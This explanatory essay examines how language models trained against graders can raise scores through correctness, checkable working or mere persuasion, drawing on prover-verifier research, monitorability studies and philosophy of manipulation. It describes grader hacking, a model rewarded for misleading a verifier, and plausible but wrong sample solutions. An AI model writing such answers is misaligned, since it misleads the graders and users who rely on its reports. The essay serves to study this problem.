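# Legibility and persuasion in answers optimized for graders

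## How graded answers gain score

Legibility and convincingness both affect the mark a grader gives a written answer. An answer is legible, roughly, if the grader can confirm it when it is right and find the error when it is wrong. It is convincing if it inclines the grader to accept it, whether or not it is right. A teacher marking homework seldom needs to distinguish the two, but developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do, because training these models on very large numbers of scored answers strengthens whatever raised the score.

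### Training on a score

Models learn to write higher-scoring answers through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The model in training, called the policy, receives a question and writes an answer, or more often several. A grader scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplifies the adjustment to a product of two terms. The first is the direction in which to move the parameters to make a given answer more likely, and the second is a single number for how good the answer was. A negative number reverses the direction, making the answer less likely. The grader usually scores the whole answer at once, so a good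 sentence within it gets no separate score.

The number is often relative. In one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's number is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, so an answer only has to beat the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic graders, point out that the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

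### Who does the grading

The simplest grader is a program with an answer key. Lambert gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20, where a short piece of code extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. If the task is to write software, the grader runs the policy's program on test inputs. These checks take little compute, but they work only when a program can determine whether an answer is correct. Lambert contrasts the prime number question with a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. To score that explanation, a grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list other such tasks, including summaries of long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on value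 judgments. They add that developers who had correct labels for these tasks would simply use them instead of another grader.

For tasks without an answer key, the first graders were people, who read two answers to the same question and picked the better one. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a reward model to the choices people have made and use it to grade answers in their place. The reward model is a language model that gives any answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first answer leads by two points, it is about 88%.

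Two other kinds of model serve as graders. A verifier is a model trained on answers labelled right or wrong to predict whether a new answer is correct. (Some authors, including Gupta and Joshi, call every automatic check a verifier.) A judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions about what to look for and has no special training for grading. OpenAI's *Graders*, a developers' guide to a service the company is retiring, covers several of these options, from exact text comparison to a prompted judge. It recommends the judge for rich, open-ended answers that code can't grade adequately.

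Low cost is a large part of the judge's appeal. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a verdict from a strong model costs less than a cent. Developers can therefore afford to ask the judge about the same answer repeatedly. Kenton and colleagues poll their judge eight times on each answer and use the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes earn 0.75. Their judge sees only the answer, not the policy's private reasoning, which many current models write before they answer.

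For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the standard calculation, in which the judge returns true or false on each criterion and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible well outside mathematics, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they also make it depend strongly on the grader's quality. A judge often only reads the answer, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that it may then struggle to establish whether the answer meets a criterion, even when the rubric names the right one.

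### Five answers about a jacket

A small example shows what reading alone can miss. A jacket costs 80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price? The correct answer is 100. A common mistake is to add 20% back to the sale price, which gives 96. Here are five answers a policy might write:

| Name | What the grader reads | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare 100 | "100." | Yes |
| Checked 100 | "100. Check: 20% of 100 is 20, and 100 − 20 = 80." | Yes |
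| Expert 100 | "100. Anyone with experience in retail pricing will recognise this at once." | Yes |
| Bare 96 | "96." | No |
| Tidy 96 | "The discount was 20%. To reverse it, we add 20% to the sale price: 80 × 1.2 = 96. The original price was therefore 96." | No |

The last column records agreement with the ground truth, which is the known correct answer or a test that settles correctness. Here the ground truth is the number 100, whether or not the grader sees it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correctness from convincingness. The correctness indicator is 1 if the proposed answer matches the ground truth and 0 if it does not. The convincingness score is the verifier's output, a number between 0 and 1. Bare 100 has a correctness indicator of 1 however low its convincingness score.

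Ground truth depends on what the designer chooses to reward. A solution that says "the discount was 20, and 80 + 20 = 100" confuses a percentage with an amount and reaches the right number by luck, but it matches the answer key. Gupta and Joshi observe that passing such an answer is a grading error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, though most training takes the final answer as the standard.

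The line of working in checked 100 applies the discount to the proposed price and compares the result with the price on the tag. The same check shows that 96 is wrong, because 20% of 96 is 19.2, and 96 − 19.2 = 76.8, not 80. A policy that attached this line to 96 would have to print either 76.8 or a false subtraction, and a grader with a calculator would catch either one.

The working in tidy 96 gives no such help. The arithmetic is correct, since 80 × 1.2 is 96. The mistake is in the sentence before the calculation. The shop took 20% off the original price, but the answer adds 20% of the sale price. A grader who reworks the arithmetic line by line will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the grader has to ask which price the 20% was taken from, and nothing in the answer prompts that question.

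Real models also produce wrong solutions with correct arithmetic. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's short account of the work by Kirchner and colleagues, includes one from a model rewarded for misleading a verifier. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The model multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna, then 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father. Both products are correct, but the model should have multiplied Aliya's age by 3, not 5.

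A competent grader can run the jacket check unaided, so for that problem a bare answer of 100 is as good as one that includes the check. On a hard problem, finding a check can take much longer than reading one, so a grader short of time or ability depends on what the answer supplies.

### Three ways to a higher score

The five answers show all three ways a policy can improve its score. It can give the correct answer, 100, where it used to give 96. It can make a correct answer easier to check, as checked 100 does compared with bare 100. Or it can make an answer more convincing whether or not it is right, as expert 100 does compared with bare 100 and tidy 96 does compared with bare 96. The remark about retail experience carries no information about the price, so it could accompany 96 without changing a word.

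These changes cannot be told apart by appearance. The checked answer of 100 and the tidy answer of 96 both include working in the same calm tone, so a grader who likes to see working will like both. The check also makes the answer more convincing, as it should. A rise in convincingness alone is therefore not enough to tell which change produced it.

How much each change earns depends on the grader. Two terms help to describe this. The acceptance rate is the share of answers that the grader accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* answers that it accepts. Take first a program that knows the ground truth. It accepts the three answers of 100 and rejects both answers of 96, so its acceptance rate is three in five and its false-positive rate is zero. Then take a hurried judge that accepts any answer with some supporting text. It accepts checked 100, expert 100 and tidy 96, and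 turns down the two bare numbers. Its acceptance rate is also three in five, but it has accepted one wrong answer of two, a false-positive rate of 50%. (Five answers are far too few for a real measurement.)

In GRPO, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the group's average is 0.6 and its standard deviation about 0.49 under either grader. An accepted answer gets (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or about +0.8, and a rejected one about −1.2. The program with the key reinforces all three versions of 100 equally, so training doesn't favor adding a check or boasting of expertise. The hurried judge makes the tidy 96, which is wrong, more likely and the bare 100, which is right, less likely, even though both graders accept the same share of answers.

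Gupta and Joshi give a general formula for the damage that grading errors do. In it, ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the grader rejects. If the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the average reward is ρ⁺ for wrong answers and ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) for right ones. Subtracting the group's average removes the shared ρ⁺, leaving the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ to steer the policy. This factor is the grader's discrimination, which equals its acceptance rate on right answers minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. For the hurried judge it is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6, so the formula would predict slow progress in the right direction.

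The prediction is worthless here because the formula's condition fails. The hurried judge responds to supporting text, not correctness. Its discrimination is 1/6 only because two of the three right answers happened to include such text, compared with one of the two wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi call this kind of error systematic because it depends on a feature of the answer, unlike random error, which has no pattern. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error. If it learns to add a supporting sentence to every answer, the judge accepts them all, so the false-positive rate rises to 100% and discrimination falls to zero. The rewards within each group are then equal, so training no longer distinguishes 100 from 96. A grader's false-positive rate therefore depends on the answers it receives, and training changes those answers.

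Real judges are better than this one, but policies do sometimes learn to exploit them, a failure that OpenAI's guide calls grader hacking. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while a model's are consistent but more biased, so a model judge may be easier to exploit than a crowd of people. Consistency is convenient for the developer, but it also means that a trick that works once will probably work again.

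### What a single number leaves out

A judge may well notice that expert 100 shows no working and say so in its comments. But as Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, standard reinforcement learning keeps only the judge's final score and discards its written analysis, so the algorithm can't distinguish between answers with equal scores. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information and doesn't separately record the judge's reasons. If checked 100 and expert 100 both get a 10, the policy has no incentive to prefer the one with the check.

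A rubric asks about correctness and presentation separately, but the usual formula adds the verdicts together, so a wrong answer can still gain score from its presentation. Suppose a rubric for the jacket gives weight 5 to a correct price, 3 to visible working and 2 to clear writing. Bare 100 earns 7 of 10 points and bare 96 earns 2. Tidy 96 earns 5 even when the judge marks the price wrong, so the misleading steps more than double the reward for 96. If the judge misses the error, tidy 96 earns all 10 points and beats bare 100.

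*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that evaluators should assess the validity, task completion and presentation quality of open-ended answers separately instead of combining them into one outcome. In the jacket example, this would stop neat steps from making up for a wrong price. It would not help when the judge wrongly accepts 96 as the price, because the correctness verdict itself is mistaken.

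## What it means for an answer to be legible

An answer can be legible to one grader but not to another. Kirchner and colleagues informally define a model's outputs as legible to people if people accept them as correct and can't be fooled by similar-looking wrong outputs. Both conditions are necessary because a grader could meet the first by accepting every answer, or the second by rejecting every answer, without making any use of the text.

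### Answer, grader and clock

The second half of the definition concerns how the grader would treat a wrong answer in the same format, even if no such answer exists. A grader's acceptance of "100. Check: 20% of 100 is 20, and 100 − 20 = 80" therefore doesn't establish that the answer is legible. If the price given were 96, the subtraction would expose the error, whereas the earlier boast of retail experience would suit either price. Because a single acceptance proves so little, Kirchner and colleagues apply their exact version of the idea, a pair of conditions called completeness and soundness, to everything a model writes rather than to one answer at a time.

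Whether a reader can check an answer depends as much on time as on ability. In their tests with people, Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds for each solution, and they describe this as only one of many ways to measure legibility. Given ten minutes with the tidy answer that reached 96 by adding 20% to the sale price, most adults would at some point take 20% off 96 and notice that they don't get 80. With only ten seconds, many would confirm that 80 × 1.2 is 96 and miss the error.

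What the grader can see apart from the answer also matters. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, an online essay, argues that language models explain their work badly to people partly because the judge in training often reads the record of a whole session, so the model loses nothing by leaving information out of its final message. A user who has only that message can't check it as the judge can. One commenter wonders whether models would write better if the judge saw a random fragment instead of the whole record. Another objects to using a weak model as a stand-in for an uninformed person, arguing that the two misunderstand in different ways. If that is right, a weak model's success in understanding an answer is only slight evidence that people would understand it, and any claim that an answer is legible should specify the reader.

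### Wrong and easy to check

Legible answers can be wrong. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog *Aceso Under Glass*, spot-checks the claims in nonfiction books. She calls a work epistemically legible if a reader can easily find the claims that its conclusions rest on and work out how to check them. Her example of a very legible claim gives an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700, names a way of interpreting tax records and cites a source. The claim is probably false, because she typed the figure at random. "Historically, England was rich" may well be true, but it doesn't include anything a sceptic could look up.

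Van Nostrand thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, and she thanks Dweck for making it easy to say where. Dweck reported the words experimenters used to praise the children in one of her studies. She also reported that they told every child, whatever the real score, that he or she had solved at least 80% of the problems attempted. Van Nostrand objects to lying to children, and she can do so with confidence because Dweck specified the lie. If Dweck had written only that she encouraged some children and discouraged others, a critic would have had to guess what happened. A critic of a vague claim must imagine every reason someone might have for it and answer all of them, which a grader with 45 seconds won't do.

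Some texts look easy to check but aren't, so a reader's impression of checkability is poor evidence until somebody attempts the check. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that open with precise, well-cited numbers of neurons and neurotransmitters, then hint that a pill works on them without saying how. A more instructive example is James C. Scott's history of the earliest states, *Against the Grain*, which misled her, apparently unintentionally. She expected it to be the easiest spot check she had ever done because Scott labels his sources and conclusions so clearly. When she tried to verify his date for the first walled state, she found that the preface, the introduction and the first three chapters never define "state", which she hadn't noticed when she read them before.

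### Clear prose and short prose

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) complain in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers use "legible" in different ways. Some mean only that a person can read and follow the text. By that standard, the tidy answer of 96 is very legible because it has short sentences and familiar words, even though it contains an error that reading won't reveal.

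Bad prose makes an answer less legible, though. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* lists habits that infuriate people who work with coding models, including invented jargon and the use of "the report", "the document" and "the deliverable" for the same thing. If a grader has 45 seconds and spends 30 of them working out that these are one document, only 15 are left for the argument. The essay treats clear expression and truthfulness as separate abilities. A commenter adds that a model can be articulate about an unwelcome truth or a welcome falsehood, and that graders can't use a rubric for clarity to tell the two apart. So clear writing makes an answer easier to check, but graders still have to check whether it is true.

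Brevity is a worse guide to legibility, because a short answer takes less time to read but may take far more to verify when the grader has to reconstruct what the writer left out. Roytburg and colleagues give the extreme case of a reasoning text that consists only of "the answer is 5". It contains no repetition or false starts and would score perfectly on most measures of efficiency.

### Checked without being understood

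Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the danger of illegible output with a sorting program they adapt from the bitonic sorter, a fast method that compares and swaps many pairs of items at once. A newcomer would find almost no clue in the code to why it works, and a person with 45 seconds to read it could hardly tell it from a version with one wrong index.

A sorting program can be illegible to an unaided reader but legible to someone who can run it. If the program only compares and swaps items at positions fixed in advance, a theorem called the zero-one principle guarantees that it sorts every list of a given length if it sorts every list of that length made up of zeros and ones. For 16 items, that means 65,536 small tests, which a laptop finishes almost at once. The tests establish whether the program sorts, but they don't show how it sorts, and a failed test doesn't locate the faulty line.

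A formal proof can be easy for a program to check and hard for a person to follow. In a proof assistant such as Lean, every step is written in a language so exact that a small program can check that it follows from what came before. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so few texts are more legible to any grader. Most mathematicians couldn't follow thousands of lines of such a proof, but they don't need to. They still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means in English.

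The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, separated correctness from understanding in their 2027 rules. The program committee observes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. Reviewers may use language models to help validate a paper's correctness, and the paper remains the main thing they evaluate. But each submission must also include a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work, chiefly so that the committee can be sure the authors understand it. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, predicts that this will work for now because generating a fake video of an author would cost too much.

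A correct proof can meet the definition of legibility even if its author can't explain it, though such a proof is a poor basis for a conference talk. Kirchner and colleagues hold that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That seems right for a grader who needs a verdict, but researchers who meet to learn from one another have good reason to put understanding first.

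### Justifications written afterwards

A model's working can also be legible without being faithful, that is, without reporting how the model actually reached the answer. Suppose a model says that 8,051 is not a prime number and writes 83 × 97 in support. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this, whether the model found the factors by trial division or recalled them from its training data. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which requires only that a reader can verify the solution, from explainability, which is an attempt to account for a model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is correct.

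The distinction now matters in practice because models can reach hard answers without writing down any working. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and a separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra.

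If a model answers without writing out its steps and somebody then asks to see its working, it must compose a justification after the fact. On a competition problem, that justification can be a complete, valid proof, which a grader can check just as well as one the model wrote while solving the problem.

Faithfulness matters more when the stated reasons can't settle the question. A model that recommends a supplier might list three true advantages and omit the factor that determined its choice. The grader can verify all three and still be wrong about whether the supplier is the best one. Faithfulness also matters for Taylor and colleagues' aim of catching an AI agent doing something undesirable by reading its actions and reasoning. A sound proof written afterwards establishes that the theorem is true but reveals little about what else the agent was doing.

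### Right answers with invalid working

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how safe it is for a grader to trust a model's steps because its final answer matches the key. They used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check a model's working line by line. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid working with no superfluous steps. They then tested the models on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

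| Operations in the problem | Correct final answers | Share of correct answers with invalid working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had invalid working. Nearly half of these were malformed in a way a reader could spot from the text alone, and the program couldn't parse most of them. The other 384 passed every check on form and arithmetic, but almost all of them used the wrong quantity in some step. In one of the paper's examples, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gives the right total. As with the tidy 96, a grader can find the fault only by going back to the problem.

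Puduppully and colleagues rightly warn against applying the 31.6% figure to large commercial models. Their models were tiny, and the arithmetic wraps around at 23, so there are only 23 possible answers. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Bad working probably reaches the right number by luck more often here than in ordinary arithmetic. The trend is harder to dismiss, since the models were trained only on valid working and nothing in their training rewarded deception.

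In a second experiment, the researchers scrambled the opening of each worked solution in the training data, destroying about a fifth of the text. Models trained on this data scored 60.1% on the longest problems, slightly better than models trained on clean text, but none of their solutions passed the checker. Written steps can evidently help a model calculate even when they are useless to a grader. The experiments don't measure faithfulness, and a model that writes an invalid solution may still have calculated correctly.

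Anyone measuring legibility therefore has to decide whether "correct" applies only to the final answer or also to the working. Kirchner and colleagues asked their human graders to judge the whole solution, so by their standard a grader who accepts the manatee solution has made a mistake.

### Handing unfinished reasoning to a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues looked for a way to measure legibility using weak models as readers. They had 12 openly available models each attempt 7,033 problems: 5,000 in competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). This produced 84,396 reasoning traces. A trace is the text a model writes for itself before it answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about answers written for a grader.

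The researchers kept the problems that all the large models had solved and cut each trace off at many points. They gave each fragment to a much smaller model, which could add up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before it had to answer. Transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy across all the cut-off points. If it solved 20% of problems after reading a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% at the end, the average would be 52.5%. A second measure is how evenly the small model's first successes are spread along the trace, so a trace that reveals the answer in its first line scores low.

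More accurate models tended to be less helpful. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.39, and correcting for length barely changed it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but came eleventh of the 12 for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B, at 58%, came second. The pattern has exceptions, though. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 70% for accuracy, behind only the two GPT-OSS models, and came first and third for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.36 for the correlation, which is far too narrow to reflect how the result might change with a different dozen models.

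Longer traces generally helped the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. The ranking of models stayed much the same when the researchers used only fragments from before the answer first appeared, so early mention of the answer in long traces does not fully explain the result.

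Helping a weak model finish a problem is still different from helping it catch an error, because a reader can finish by accepting the text and building on it, but has to question the text to find a mistake. The fragment "The original price was 100, so" is very helpful for finishing the jacket problem and useless for checking it. The researchers computed transfer utility only from traces that ended in the right answer, so the measure contains no information about wrong ones. A model could get the same score even if weak readers followed its mistaken reasoning just as readily.

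In a separate test, Roytburg and colleagues used weak models as monitors to judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and adjusted the rest to match. On the mathematics problems, traces from models with high transfer utility were easier to judge. For one monitor, transfer utility's correlation with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Its correlation with recall, the share of wrong traces that the monitor flagged, was weaker, at 0.62 for inserted errors and 0.71 for natural ones.

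Recall matters most here because it measures the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags. On the law school puzzles with inserted errors, high transfer utility again went with fewer false alarms (a correlation of 0.82 with precision), but its correlation with recall was −0.32, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These traces helped the monitor avoid flagging good reasoning but didn't help it notice bad reasoning, which is the part of legibility that protects a grader. On the science questions, no relationship remained after correcting for length. The researchers think this is because checking graduate-level science takes facts that small models don't have and can't derive from the trace.

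Roytburg and colleagues caution that these results are correlational, and that training a model for higher transfer utility might not make it easier to monitor. Current training is unlikely to show whether it would. They also scored the traces with two openly available reward models, and on problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlation between those scores and transfer utility was −0.09 for one and −0.08 for the other. A policy trained against either reward model would therefore gain almost no reward by writing reasoning that a weaker reader could use.

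## What makes persuasion of a grader illegitimate

An answer can be convincing for good or bad reasons. In the jacket problem, the check was a good reason to accept 100, and the boast of retail experience was a bad one. Philosophers have long argued about which kinds of persuasion are fair, usually with human speakers and listeners in mind. To be useful for graded answers, an account of fair persuasion must also apply when the writer is a trained policy and the grader may be another model.

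### Knowledge and belief

One of the oldest distinctions between kinds of persuasion comes from Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Socrates asks Gorgias, a teacher of public speaking, what his art produces. They agree that knowledge differs from belief because only belief can be false. Teachers and orators both persuade, so there must be two kinds of persuasion, one that gives knowledge and one that gives belief without knowledge. Gorgias concedes that speeches in the law courts give only belief, while teaching arithmetic gives knowledge.

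Socrates blames this partly on a lack of time, remarking in Plato's dialogue that an orator couldn't teach a crowd such important matters quickly. The people who judged solutions for Kirchner and colleagues were in much the same position, since they had 45 seconds for each one.

The distinction works well for the jacket. A grader who takes 20% off 100 and gets 80 knows that the price is right, while a grader who trusts the boast has a true belief and no grounds for it. But belief without instruction is often acceptable. A passenger who reads a departure time on a station board hasn't worked out the timetable, and nobody has wronged her. Gorgias points out that Athens owed its walls and harbours to the advice of the politicians Themistocles and Pericles, not to its builders. Plato's distinction is about what the listener ends up with and doesn't settle whether the speaker did anything wrong.

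### Influence that avoids reasoning

Many modern philosophers look instead at how an influence works on the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews attempts to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason. The strongest example for this idea is subliminal advertising as people imagine it. A message flashes up too briefly to notice, and the viewer buys a drink without having weighed any reason to.

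Taken literally, the definition excludes most everyday manipulation, such as exaggeration and guilt trips, which distort a person's deliberation but don't replace it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Their definition covers misdirection but not nagging or peer pressure, because the targets know what is happening. Defining manipulation as all non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

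Framing is a difficult case, and it matters for graders because every answer has to take some form. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to mention one figure first, so is it manipulative to choose the more persuasive one? In the encyclopedia's analogy, Jones is in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the need for some layout doesn't excuse one that draws attention away from a weak step.

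Selective evidence is a more serious problem for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Suppose a model recommends a supplier for its low prices, wide range and helpful staff, all of them real, but omits that a third of its deliveries arrive late. The grader reasons from those advantages to a favourable verdict, so the omission exploits the grader's reasoning rather than bypassing it. The accounts that the encyclopedia calls trickery accounts handle this case better. They treat manipulation as leading someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something that matters less.

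Any account based on mental processes is harder to apply when the grader is a model. Even for people, the encyclopedia reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. It is harder still to say what would count as bypassing a judge model's reasoning. A judge that gives long answers higher marks may be treating length as a sign of care or simply responding to length, and the score is the same in both cases.

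### Means that favour the truth

Another test is whether a means of persuasion helps truths more than falsehoods, regardless of how it works. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described this test in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He distinguishes symmetric weapons, such as a punch, which work equally well for anyone, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right. His main example of an asymmetric weapon is logical debate, because people who defend a truth can usually find better evidence for it.

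Rhetoric is symmetric, since both Martin Luther King and Hitler moved crowds with it. Documentaries are too. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and who owes his life to tobacco-funded research. Alexander thinks people who rely on symmetric methods can win only by coincidence, but he still advises using them because opponents will. His criterion is therefore about which methods improve beliefs in the long run, and using a symmetric one isn't always wrong.

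The idea applies to graded answers if right and wrong answers replace good and bad people. In an invented example, a grader accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the answers have no supporting text. If every answer includes a line of checking, the rates become 95% and 10%, so discrimination, the gap between the two rates, rises from 20 percentage points to 85. If every answer instead includes a boast of expertise, the rates become 75% and 55%. Discrimination is still 20 points, but the grader accepts more wrong answers than it did without the boast.

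The test compares the same answers with and without the feature. It isn't enough for a feature to appear more often in right answers. Long answers might be right more often than short ones because the policy writes more on questions it is better at answering. A grader who noticed this could use length as a clue for a while, but padding would still help a wrong answer as much as a right one.

Alexander claims an advantage for logic only in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allows that these may never occur. He later gave a counterexample in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). An extra hour of study doesn't always bring a person closer to the truth, even if someone with unlimited time and intelligence might always reach it. If the easy arguments favour one side and the hard ones favour the other, a careful student will change sides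 several times. At 15, Alexander thought minimum wages helped the poor. By 20 he thought they destroyed jobs, and by 25 he thought they probably helped after all. At 30 he was hopelessly confused, because he knew of one analysis of 64 studies that found no harm and a review of more than 100 that found a great deal of harm.

When there is little time to explain, the wrong side can have an advantage because, as Alexander writes, "the most legible side naturally wins". He would like to pay members of Congress and other senior US officials $1 million a year. He estimates that this would cost about $2 a person and would pay for itself many times over if it attracted even slightly better candidates. But he would expect to lose on television to anyone who asked why millionaires need a raise while single mothers go hungry.

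By "legible" Alexander means easy to put into words and defend. A grader also needs to be able to test an answer, and a slogan can be easy to follow but impossible to test. Still, his objection applies to graded answers. The same worked argument might help right answers more when the grader has an hour and wrong answers more when the grader has 45 seconds, so which answers it favors depends, as legibility does, on the grader and the time limit.

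### What the writer intends

Two people can give the same bad argument, one because she believes it and the other because he knows it will work. Many people would say that only he is being manipulative. Several accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make this difference central. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly disguises bad reasons as good ones. Michael Klenk requires only negligence, which he describes as using a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the other person. On his account, a salesman who has never considered whether his sales pitch informs anyone would be manipulative.

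These accounts are hard to apply to a policy, because reinforcement learning doesn't require it to intend anything. A policy can become more persuasive without becoming more correct, even if nobody plans it. Some models may also form something like intentions, but we can't tell from the text of an answer. The tidy answer of 96 would read the same whether it came from a mistake or a plan. Klenk's idea of negligence seems to fit better, since the reward depends on the truth only as far as the grader can detect it. But negligence is a failure to take care, and it is unclear whether a policy can take care.

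In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how something can have a function that nobody intended, an idea he adapts from A. W. Eaton and Ruth Millikan. If people keep reproducing a feature of an artifact because of some effect it has, that effect is part of the artifact's function, whatever the designer had in mind. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen gives the example of junk food. A company that tries many recipes and keeps whatever sells may end up exploiting its customers' appetite for sugar and salt without meaning to. Training a policy on a grader's scores can similarly produce a policy that exploits the grader, even if nobody intended it.

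The parallel is good, but it doesn't separate fair persuasion from unfair. A line such as "Check: 20% of 100 is 20" also survives training because it raises acceptance, so it has the same function as the boast. We can tell them apart by applying Alexander's test again and asking whether each would have worked just as well for 96.

### Nguyen's argument about clarity

Nguyen's main subject is how clear presentation can mislead people who are trying to think well. He doesn't put it down to laziness or bad character. His argument has three premises:

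1. People with limited time and attention use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough.
2. That feeling can occur without real understanding.
3. A manipulator can therefore fake it to end an inquiry early, and can do so most cheaply when free of any duty to be accurate.

Nguyen supposes that people take confusion as a reason to keep investigating and clarity as a reason to move on, though he says this needs more empirical study. He argues that people need a rough sign of what can wait because nobody could check everything. In *Hostile Epistemology*, he recalls a week in which he failed to look into his children's new vitamins, the background of a doctor he saw, and whether an updated university spreadsheet still calculated grades correctly.

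One objection is that graders often stop for other reasons. A person given 45 seconds stops when the time is up, and a judge model processes the whole answer however clear it is. Nguyen's comparison with stage magic suggests a reply. The magician makes the hand that does the trick look boring, so the audience watches the other one. A grader with limited time still has to choose which lines to examine, and the clearest lines may get the least attention. For a judge model, the premise can be weakened so that it doesn't involve feelings: some features of an answer might make the judge less likely to find its errors.

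The premise may also be too mild. *The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) argues that an experience of clarity can compel belief despite counterevidence. If so, a grader given more time could still be misled.

**Clarity without understanding.** Nguyen reports studies of fluency, the ease with which people process information. People more readily believed familiar ideas and statements in a more readable typeface, although neither familiarity nor a typeface makes a statement true.

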